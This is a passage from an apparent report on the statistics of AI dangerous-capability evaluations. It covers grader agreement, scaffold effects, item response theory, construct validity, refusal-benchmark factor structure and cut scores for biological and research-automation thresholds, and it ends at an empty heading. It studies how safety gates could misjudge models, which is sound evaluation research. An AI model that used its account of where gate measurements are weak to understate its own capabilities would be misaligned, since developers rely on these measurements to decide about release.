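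On three other sets of questions, the same six graders had limits of 0.829 or more, so this limit is not a general property of AI graders. When Anand asked graders which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, the limit rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Comparing pairs is also less useful for checking a system against a threshold than for ranking systems, unless the evaluator has a reference answer known to be at the threshold.

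Reliability in Anand's sense concerns how well a test tells systems apart, but a gate also requires comparing each system's score with a fixed threshold. A constant error, like that of a bathroom scale that always reads too high, cancels out when systems are compared with each other but not when they are compared with the threshold. Generalizability theory calls the error in comparing systems relative error, and the error in estimating a system's position on the score scale absolute error. Absolute error can't be smaller than relative error, and it may be much larger.

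*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with three human experts while testing 12 commercial models on chemical and biological questions. The experts agreed closely on how well the models resisted attempts to extract dangerous help (intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on how usable the harmful answers were (0.85). The grader ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores averaged 23.8 and 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore used it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. Subtracting a fixed number of points would remove the average difference, but at a rank correlation of 0.63 the grader and the experts would still often disagree about individual answers.

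Percent agreement can make graders look more reliable than they are. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of the answers and agree with each other on 90%. If each had passed 90% at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the greatest possible excess. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44.

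*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share in the whole field may differ. For scores that decide whether a developer releases a system, he proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Even that level of agreement would not show that the graders are right, because AI graders from the same developer may make the same mistakes. Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, so a panel from one family provides fewer independent opinions than it has members.

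Software can also create false agreement. When Anand first asked the graders to score each answer three times, 99.8% of the repeats came back identical because the service was returning stored copies of the first response. Anand discovered this by checking the response identifiers, and would otherwise have concluded that the graders were almost perfectly consistent.

### The scaffold in Anthropic's kernel task

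Changing the scaffold can change a score more than any of these. In one of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research, a model must speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. By Anthropic's estimates, the change of scaffold raised the result from a little under 8 hours of expert work to more than 40.

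More runs with the standard scaffold would probably not have revealed this gap. Averaging the two results wouldn't help either, because the scaffolds are not interchangeable samples. The threshold concerns what the model can do with the best scaffold someone is likely to build, so 427 is the more relevant figure. An even better scaffold might raise that figure.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold, rather than on the kernel task, where the model's average had already passed the formal cutoff of a 100-fold speedup. But the company cited the 427-fold result when it called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

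Both speedups are also the best of many attempts, whereas a true score is an average. A maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts, and it can depend on one lucky run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists a best speedup of 252-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 on the standard scaffold. That is higher than the 190-fold speedup of its successor, Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as performing substantially better on the task than earlier models.

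A best-of-several score may still be the right one if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise success. The choice of score greatly affects the result. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

The evidence indicates that models do not gain equally from a better scaffold, so a developer cannot reliably measure the gain once and apply it to later models. Devstral-2, another of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of problems in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a more elaborate one called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, did slightly better there than in the minimal scaffold. An evaluator would therefore have judged Devstral-2 to be twice as good as DeepSWE-preview using only the minimal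 scaffold, but about equal to it using only R2E-Gym.

Gringras tested safety behaviour, not dangerous capabilities, and found that one scaffold had opposite effects on two models. The scaffold divided each question among several workers and combined their answers. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Across the whole study, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, partly because such effects cancel out in an average, so a developer deciding about one model needs to know the effect on that model.

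### When the models are close together

Reliability fell from 0.84 to 0.36 when the learners were of similar ability, although the typical error stayed the same. Psychometricians call this effect range restriction, and it also occurs with AI models. Suppose a benchmark has an error SD of 0.05. For a mixed group of old and new models whose true scores have an SD of 0.20, its reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0025), or 0.94. For a group of only frontier models, whose true scores have an SD of 0.04, its reliability is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0025), or 0.39.

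Medical examiners have the same problem. In the British MRCP exams, only doctors who have passed Part 1 may sit the Part 2 written paper, so the candidates are fairly similar and reliability looks poor. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* argues that examiners should therefore judge an exam by its standard error. The advice suits capability thresholds even better, because a threshold concerns one model's distance from a fixed mark, however much other models' scores vary.

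The effect is large in real data. When Anand compared only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of questions. A reliability figure calculated from so few models is also very uncertain. Using six models, Gringras estimated a reliability of 0.251 for a combined safety score, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.879, which rules out only excellent reliability.

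### Precision that depends on ability

So far the standard error has been a single number for the whole test, but a test can be precise for some candidates and nearly useless for others. Asking learner drivers to reverse around a corner may separate weak drivers from average ones without distinguishing between two drivers who both find it easy.

Item response theory takes account of this by putting test-takers and items on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ succeeds on an item is:

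P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises around that point. An item is most informative about test-takers who might either pass or fail it, which the information function expresses as:

I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. On a test of 20 items with a = 1 and b = 0, each item provides 0.25 units of information about a model with ability 0, so the total is 5 and the standard error is 0.45. A model with ability 3 solves about 95% of the items, so the total is only 0.90 and the standard error is 1.05, more than twice as large.

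The error in a raw score follows the opposite pattern from the error in an ability estimate. Livingston (1981), in *Estimation of the Conditional Standard Error of Measurement for Stratified Tests*, notes that raw-score error is largest for test-takers who get about half the items right and smaller for those with nearly perfect scores. In the example, it falls from 0.11 at ability 0 to 0.05 at ability 3. Near the top of the scale, the score varies little from run to run, but it also changes little with ability, so a score of 95% with a narrow error bar can leave the model's ability very uncertain. For a threshold decision, the most useful items are those that a model right at the threshold would solve about half the time.

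Anthropic used this approach for Claude Mythos Preview. It fitted an item response model to results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, treating each benchmark as an item, to place all the models on one scale of general capability. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the scale had wide error bars, as the information function predicts. Anthropic then estimated that its recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as its earlier progress, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. The company's research threshold refers to a doubling. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it, partly because it traced the gains to human research, not AI, through interviews with staff.

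Two evaluators can also get different ability estimates from the same data. Jo and Wilson explain that two models with the same percentage of correct answers may receive different estimates if they answer different items correctly, because some items discriminate better than others. An evaluator who reports the percentage in effect weights every item equally.

### Are a few related models a population?

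An exam board estimates item difficulty from thousands of largely unrelated candidates. AI evaluators have far fewer models to work with. A handful of companies built most of them, often from overlapping data and sometimes as successive versions of one system. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made estimates of item difficulty and model rankings unstable.

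The usual ways of enlarging the sample don't fully solve this. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompts each. Anthropic counts different configurations of a model, such as with and without written reasoning, as separate models. FUSE estimates hazardous knowledge with an item response model fitted to 12 models from four families. In each case the number of independent test-takers is probably smaller than the number in the analysis, so error bars calculated as if every test-taker were independent will be too narrow.

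Costa similarly objects that 52 of the 71 quantitative findings on AI progress in his audit came from one METR programme, which estimates the length of tasks that models can complete. Any flaw in the programme's tasks or statistical methods could affect all 52 findings, so they are not independent replications.

These objections mostly don't affect the standard error for a single model, because Miller's formula requires only that model's own answers and a pool of tasks. They do apply fully to item difficulties, ability scales and reliability coefficients. Developers also can't avoid them by asking people how hard the items are. When NIST estimated item difficulty from the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

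## Checking that the tests measure the named capability

A test can have a small standard error and still measure the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale can give consistent but wrong readings. Checking either one requires something to compare it with. Driving examiners can compare pass marks with later crash records. Developers who test whether models help with biological weapons have no equivalent records, because those would have to come from real attacks.

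### A network of expected relations

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed a method for cases like this, where no outside standard is good enough to settle what a test measures. The tester writes down how the construct should relate to other things, then checks whether the scores show those relations. Cronbach and Meehl called the expected relations a nomological network.

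Their example is a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If the test really measured academic ambition, its scores should also correlate with social class and career plans, but they don't. The anxiety interpretation gains support because it predicts both the correlations that were found and the absence of the others.

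For a test of cyberattack ability, the network might predict that high-scoring models also do well at attacking a realistic simulated computer network, that scores rise after training on software flaws, and that rewording the questions changes scores little. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Likewise, if practice on multiple-choice questions raises a model's score but doesn't improve its attacks, the score is a poor measure of attack ability.

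When a prediction fails, the tester can't tell from that result alone whether the fault lies in the test, the other measure or the idea of the construct. People also have to agree on the construct beforehand. If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggression and another counts only assault, the same evidence can convince the first that a test is valid and the second that it isn't.

### Separating the capability from the method

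A multiple-choice biology exam measures both knowledge of biology and skill at multiple-choice exams. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to separate the two. The tester measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares the correlations among all the scores.

An evaluator can test both biology and cyber ability with multiple-choice questions and with agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps using tools. The correlations below, across a group of models, are invented to show three possible outcomes.

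| Pair of tests | What they share | Valid tests | Shared method | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, biology tasks | Capability | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Cyber questions, cyber tasks | Capability | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Biology questions, cyber questions | Method | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Biology tasks, cyber tasks | Method | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Biology questions, cyber tasks | Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
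| Biology tasks, cyber questions | Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Campbell and Fiske look for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is substantial agreement between different methods of measuring the same capability. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different capabilities, even when those tests use the same method. (They also want the relations among traits to follow the same pattern under every method, but checking this takes at least three traits.)

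The "valid tests" column has both kinds of evidence. In the "shared method" column, a model's score on biology questions predicts its score on cyber questions much better than it predicts its work on biology tasks. A developer who had only the multiple-choice tests would see the 0.80 and might conclude that the two capabilities rise together. In the last column, the methods agree very well, but so do all the other scores, so there is little evidence that the biology tests measure anything specific to biology.

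Scores for different traits can correlate because the tests share a method. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have rated classmates they liked as both courteous and honest. With AI models, the shared method could be a scaffold, a grader or a strict answer format.

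Like reliability, these correlations can't reveal an error that is the same for every model. If weak elicitation lowers every model's score by ten points on both biology tests, the correlation between the tests stays the same.

### Correcting for unreliable tests

Random error weakens correlations, so an unreliable test may seem to lack convergent evidence when the underlying abilities are closely related. Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

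corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the multiple-choice tests have a reliability of 0.90, while the agentic tests, which contain only a few long tasks, have a reliability of 0.50. Biology questions correlate 0.47 with biology tasks and 0.60 with cyber questions, which looks like a shared method. The corrected figures are:

- biology questions and biology tasks: 0.47 / √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.70
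- biology questions and cyber questions: 0.60 / √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.67

The apparent method effect came mostly from the agentic tests' low reliability. But the corrected figures are so close that they provide little evidence that biology and cyber are separate capabilities.

The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If the agentic tests' reliability were really 0.25, the first corrected figure would be 0.99. An interval as wide as the one Gringras got from six models would allow almost any corrected figure. The formula also assumes that errors on the two tests are independent. If the same server faults interrupt both sets of agentic tasks, the correction exaggerates how closely the two abilities are related.

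### How often benchmark developers check

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from six leading conferences, each introducing a new or substantially changed language model benchmark. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers counted even authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, the minimum needed for convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

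Most articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.524).

Most of these benchmarks concern capability, such as reasoning or writing code, and 8.1% concern alignment. They are academic benchmarks, so the figures don't directly describe the tests that developers run in-house for their gates. Psychology has a similar problem. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists measure construct validity in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological tests are.

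### What refusal benchmarks measure

Two studies from 2026 analysed models' responses to individual items. Both concern propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do), which is the basis for most gates. They still show how poorly a benchmark's label can describe what its scores reflect.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, including two senior authors at the UK AI Security Institute, fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results, to see whether a few underlying dimensions, or factors, could account for the correlations among the benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained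 77%.

Some tests meant to measure the same thing did agree. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and models' estimated abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its average across the benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. Do-Not-Answer is also supposed to test refusal, but it shared a factor with a test of truthfulness, and that factor was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).

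The contextual harm factor combines AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by string matching, which means searching them for set phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each benchmark only by its own prescribed method, so we can't tell from their data whether the factor reflects a type of harm or the scoring method. Campbell and Fiske's design would require scoring the same responses by string matching and by another method.

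In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains models' results on even one benchmark. They began with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had 398 usable items and results for 81 models.

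The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest, scoring the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The best version with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had a log-loss of 0.258, and its log-loss was lower on every split of the data. A single refusal score therefore combines at least two tendencies, although the study doesn't establish exactly how many.

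The copyright items correlated least with the other two types, at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it. If so, a score meant to measure propensity partly measures capability. In tests of dangerous capability, propensity affects the capability score instead, because a model that refuses a question scores zero even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic avoided much of this problem in its uplift trial by removing the models' safeguards.

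Results on direct and longer requests correlated at 0.785, and treating the two types separately still improved predictions slightly after the researchers removed the copyright items. This could be a method effect, since the two types differ mainly in how they present the request.

### Is a dangerous capability separate from general ability?

On capability benchmarks, models that do well on one task usually do well on the others. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and in a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns also reviews an earlier study of 591 models, in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results.

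Psychologists call such a factor general intelligence when they find it in people. Kearns argues that in language models it is mostly a proxy for size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything. A revised analysis accounted for size and transformed the scores to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. It found three factors instead of one dominant factor, and these explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

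The evidence that size is responsible is weaker than this suggests. When Kearns used the transformation without size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have caused most of the change. Removing the estimated effect of size from each task lowered the average correlation only to 0.48. The three factors could also partly represent levels of difficulty rather than distinct abilities, because they cover progressively harder tasks and appear in progressively larger models.

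None of the 19 tasks tests a dangerous capability, so the thesis can't show whether skill with viruses or cyberattacks is separate from general ability. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar problem in psychology, from a 1936 study of a test of "social intelligence" whose parts covered memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states. Those parts had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other and 0.33 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

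Whether a similar result for virology would make a biological threshold pointless depends on what the threshold is for. Good advice helps someone trying to make a weapon whether it comes from specialised knowledge or general reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl treated arithmetic knowledge as irrelevant to a test of creativity, but only because they had defined creativity as independent of knowledge. No developer defines its thresholds as independent of general ability. Even if biology and cyber ability were perfectly correlated, they could become dangerous at different points and would still need different safeguards, since a filter for questions about viruses won't stop a cyberattack on a bank.

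If a separate biology test ranked models exactly as a general benchmark did, it would be harder to justify, because it would then be useful mainly for locating the dangerous level. A developer would also have trouble using a flat biology score to argue that a model was safe when its general ability had jumped.

Near a threshold, though, the correlation can be much lower than it is across all models. If biology ability correlates 0.90 with general ability across all models, predicting biology ability from general ability leaves a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations (√(1 − 0.90²)). Suppose that among frontier models the standard deviation of general ability is one-fifth as large, while the prediction error stays the same. The correlation among them is then 0.38, so a general score would be a poor substitute for a biology test for the models the gate concerns.

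The correlation also depends on how models have been trained so far, and most developers have trained them on a broad mix of subjects. A model specialised in biology, or trained without virology data, might not fit it. Evaluators could check whether a biology test predicts the results of realistic trials better than a general score does. They would need trial results for many models, and an eight-week laboratory study covers very few.

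### The same score from a human and a model

Developers often set their thresholds by human performance, as Anthropic did with the expert average on its virology questions. This assumes measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of success on each item, whatever group they belong to. If the assumption fails, a model and a human with the same score may differ in ability.

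Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. When they matched models on overall refusal ability, the two companies' models still differed on 13 items. When they matched models separately on direct requests, longer requests and copyright, the companies' models differed on only one. Models with similar overall ability apparently had different strengths. But the researchers estimated the abilities used for matching from the same items they were checking, which can hide real differences between the companies.

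A language model differs from a human far more than it differs from another company's model. A virologist who can answer obscure questions about laboratory methods has usually spent years working in a lab, so the answers are a fair sign of practical skill. A language model may have learned the same answers from text, so they are weaker evidence that it has that skill.

Item response theory expresses this as a difference in difficulty. A virologist and a model that are equally good at guiding someone through an experiment might both have an ability of 0, while a factual question might have a difficulty of 1 for humans and −2 for models. With a discrimination of 1, the virologist would have a 27% chance of answering correctly and the model an 88% chance. A test full of such questions would make the model look far superior. This fits the result for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which beat the experts on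 the virology questions even though Anthropic judged it well below the threshold.

Comparing the responses alone can't expose this kind of bias if every question favours models by the same amount, because the matching procedure would just produce higher ability estimates for the models. The evaluator needs some questions known to work the same way for both groups, or an independent measure such as how much each group helps a novice.

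Kearns also urges caution because people, unlike language models, don't see millions of test questions during training, and their scores can't be predicted from their size. The study of 591 models also found no acceptable fit when it sorted benchmarks into the abilities that a leading theory distinguishes in humans. These problems don't make comparison with humans impossible. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although they measure them in quite different ways, because one theory connects the two. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of skill in virology that covers both people and language models.

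### Must the attribute exist?

All these methods look for patterns of correlation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden define validity more simply in *The concept of validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlations may be evidence of validity in this sense, but they don't define it.

Kane and Messick treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used. Salaudeen and colleagues agree, and note that professional testing organisations do too. The bathroom scale shows how this view differs from that of Borsboom and his colleagues. They count the scale as a valid measure of weight, despite its bias, because weight exists and differences in weight cause differences in the readings. For Kane, the man's argument from a reading of 98 to the safety of the ladder is invalid,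 even though his weight caused the reading.

A gate is a use of scores, and even a perfect measure of a real attribute can still lead to a bad decision, so a developer has to defend the whole argument, as Kane asks. But a long argument gives the developer many ways to explain away an unwelcome result. Cronbach and Meehl warned that "rationalization is not construct validation", and that nobody can keep claiming that a test reflects a construct if the predictions repeatedly fail. Borsboom's definition makes explaining away a result harder, because it commits the developer to a claim about what causes the scores.

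Borsboom's definition is also hard to apply to the thresholds themselves, because it requires the attribute being tested to cause the test scores. Whether a model can "significantly help" a novice depends on the novice, the other tools available and the difficulty of the task, as well as on the model, so it is hard to regard this as a single attribute of the model. Someone who accepts the definition would probably test narrower attributes, such as knowledge of laboratory protocols or skill at finding errors in an experiment, and argue separately about how much a model with those attributes could help a novice.

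AI developers can test causal claims more directly than psychologists usually can. Cronbach and Meehl had to rely on cases such as patients who did worse on a maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. A developer can train two copies of a model, one with virology texts and one without, then compare their test scores and the quality of their help. If the scores differ but the help doesn't, the test is probably measuring something that matters little to the threshold. Removing the texts might weaken other abilities too, so the developer would also need tests on which the two copies should do equally well.

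## Setting the cut score

A capability threshold is a description in words, but a test produces a number, so somebody has to decide which number matches the description. Testing bodies call this standard setting. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, compares a sound procedure to due process in law. The people in charge follow reasonable rules they set beforehand and don't assume there is a correct number to find.

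### The Angoff method

The most widely used procedure takes its name from William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, recommend roughly these steps:

1. The testing body recruits 10 to 15 judges who know the subject and the candidates.
2. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, one who only just deserves to pass.
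3. Each judge goes through the test alone and estimates, for every question, how many of 100 borderline candidates would answer it correctly.
4. The judges compare and discuss their estimates, often with data on how real candidates did, and then rate the questions again.
5. The testing body averages the ratings. The result is a recommendation, which the authority that runs the exam can adjust before adopting it.

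Cizek gives an example with 13 judges and ten questions. Here are the second-round ratings of four of the judges on four of the questions, with the averages for the whole exercise.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 10 | Judge 13 | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 88.5 |
| 6 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 70.0 |
| 9 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 66.9 |
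| All ten questions | 78 | 70 | 63 | 79 | 73.8 |

The cut score is 73.8%, which in practice means answering eight out of ten questions correctly. Judge 10 alone would have set it at 63% and Judge 13 at 79%. In the first round, the judges' averages ranged more widely, from 57% to 82%.

A cut score therefore has a standard error. Estimated from the spread of the judges' averages, it was about 1.9 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. The second figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes that judges rate independently, and people who have seen each other's ratings tend to move closer together whether or not they are right.

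The method assumes that judges can picture a borderline candidate and predict what that candidate would do. A 1993 report for the US National Academy of Education questioned this assumption, called the procedure "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that the national school assessment stop using it. In 1996, Cizek noted that researchers had done little to test the criticism.

### Contrasting groups and the bookmark

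The contrasting-groups method starts from real candidates instead of an imaginary one. Judges who know the candidates' work, but not their scores, sort them into qualified and unqualified. The testing body then calculates what share of the candidates at each score is qualified, smooths these shares, and puts the cut score where the share reaches 50%, or at another point if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest theoretical basis and suggest at least 100 people in each group.

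This method assumes that judges can recognise a qualified candidate without the test. A driving instructor who has spent forty hours with a learner probably can. A developer would need a good number of models already known to be above the threshold, but Anthropic could not establish that Claude Opus 4 was above its threshold, and neither could OpenAI for ChatGPT agent.

In the bookmark method, the testing body prints the questions in order of difficulty, as estimated by item response theory. Each judge reads from the easiest onwards and places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would probably get wrong. The method's developers defined a "likely" correct answer as one with a probability of at least 67%, and this choice affects the cut score. Suppose the last question before the bookmark has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1. A candidate needs an ability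 of about 1.7 to have a 67% chance of answering it correctly, but only 1.0 to have a 50% chance. That difference of 0.7 is larger than the standard error of 0.45 for a well-matched model in the earlier 20-item example.

The bookmark method also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. NIST found that how difficult questions were for models was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. This suggests that judges who expect a model to struggle where people do would misplace the bookmark.

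### Glass's objection

Gene Glass, an educational researcher, thought it was a mistake to set cut scores at all. In *Standards and Criteria*, Glass (1976) argued that every known way of setting one is either openly arbitrary or rests on arbitrary premises. The paper appeared in a journal in 1978 and set off a short, fierce dispute.

Glass's best evidence came from a study in which the same eight judges used two methods to set the pass mark for a 180-question professional exam. In one, they sorted the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimated a borderline candidate's success on each kind, which gave a pass mark of 69%. In the other, they crossed out the wrong answers that such a candidate would reject, which gave 46%. Glass estimated that about 7% of candidates would pass by the first standard and 63% by the second.

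He also doubted that there was a correct cut score for the judges to find. Toxicologists once spoke of the "minimal lethal dose" of a poison, but dropped the idea because no dose kills all the animals while a slightly smaller one kills none. Similarly, no typing speed separates people who can work as secretaries from people who can't. The point applies at least as well to AI. A somewhat better model makes a novice's attempt to build a weapon somewhat more likely to succeed, and there may be no level of capability at which the danger begins.

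Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, reviewed the replies. The most popular was that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious, because qualified people can reason about it carefully. Zieky and Perie accept that no "true" cut score exists, but they want the testing body to record who the judges were, how it trained them, every rating in every round, and the reason for any later change. Outsiders can use this record to challenge the reasoning.

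Shepard thought this reply was sound but did not refute Glass, because candidates just above and just below the line remain almost indistinguishable however carefully the judges draw it. Other critics replied that flawed standards are better than none, which Shepard accepted only where people would have to make pass-or-fail decisions anyway and the benefits outweigh the harm from mistakes. A gate meets at least the first condition, because a developer would have to decide whether to release a model even without a cut score. A testing body that tries two methods and publishes both results at least lets everyone see how much the result depends on the method, though good records would not have closed the gap between 69% and 46%.

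Glass himself proposed giving up absolute standards and judging change instead, because people can agree that reading scores have fallen even when they can't agree on what counts as good reading. Some developers do something similar. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer shows that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe, or similar to one with adequate safeguards that the new model will share. This works well for models behind the frontier but is little help with a model stronger than all its predecessors, which is the case thresholds are meant for.

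Comparison also has a danger that Glass did not have to consider. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that if developers keep comparing new models with earlier AI systems rather than with people or tools without AI, each step may look acceptable while the total risk becomes intolerable. Glass admitted that judging change leads back to the original problem, since someone must decide how much change is too much.

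### Three cut scores for Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set cut scores that it called "benchmarks of notable capability". One was 0.80 on each of the two long virology tasks, in which a model designs a complete process for acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic built the tasks with three outside organisations. It did not explain in the card how it chose 0.80, and it referred readers to earlier system cards for details of the tests.

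Anthropic had already used this figure in May 2025, when a score above 80% on these tasks was supposed to help rule the capability in for Claude Opus 4. A year later, Anthropic treated the same score as only "notable". Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, and Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. The caution is reasonable, because these scores measure the model working alone, while the threshold concerns its help to a novice. But if 0.80 doesn't correspond to the threshold, it is hard to see why the figure should be 0.80 rather than 0.70 or 0.90.

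The cut score on the virology questions with images was 0.221, the experts' average. This number at least comes from data, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 exceeded it and Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold. Mythos Preview (0.574) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.483) both scored more than twice the cut score.

For automated research, Anthropic converted results into hours of expert work, with 40 hours as the highest level. Making a program run four times as fast counts as one hour on the kernel task but four to eight hours on a language model training task. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and their accuracy depends on the expert assumed, since a chip programming specialist might need a fraction of the time a good generalist would.

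Anthropic designed these tasks only to rule the capability out, so a model that passes them may still be unable to replace researchers. Forty hours is a working week, yet when Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, the weaknesses they reported in the model included managing "week-long ambiguous tasks" on its own. The kernel task has a clear goal and an automatic score, whereas forty hours of work on a vague research question requires other skills, such as deciding what to try and noticing that a result is wrong.

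Anthropic tied two other cut scores more closely to its thresholds. In one exercise, more than a dozen experts tried to get help with a catastrophic weapon and graded the model from 0 to 4. They matched its performance to a written description of each grade, much as judges do in the contrasting-groups method. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful signal for the threshold on known weapons. For the threshold on novel weapons, a third of the experts, and at least three, had to award a 4, the grade for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. The match between grades and thresholds is still imperfect, because grade 2 describes help that saves an expert time, while the threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic training.

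In the other exercise, biologists wrote protocols for producing a virus, and graders checked each one for 18 possible errors, any of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic set the cut score at an average of fewer than 1.8 errors. A group could pass even if every protocol contained one of these errors, so the cut score would be reached somewhat before the capability arrived. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors.

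### Humans as the yardstick

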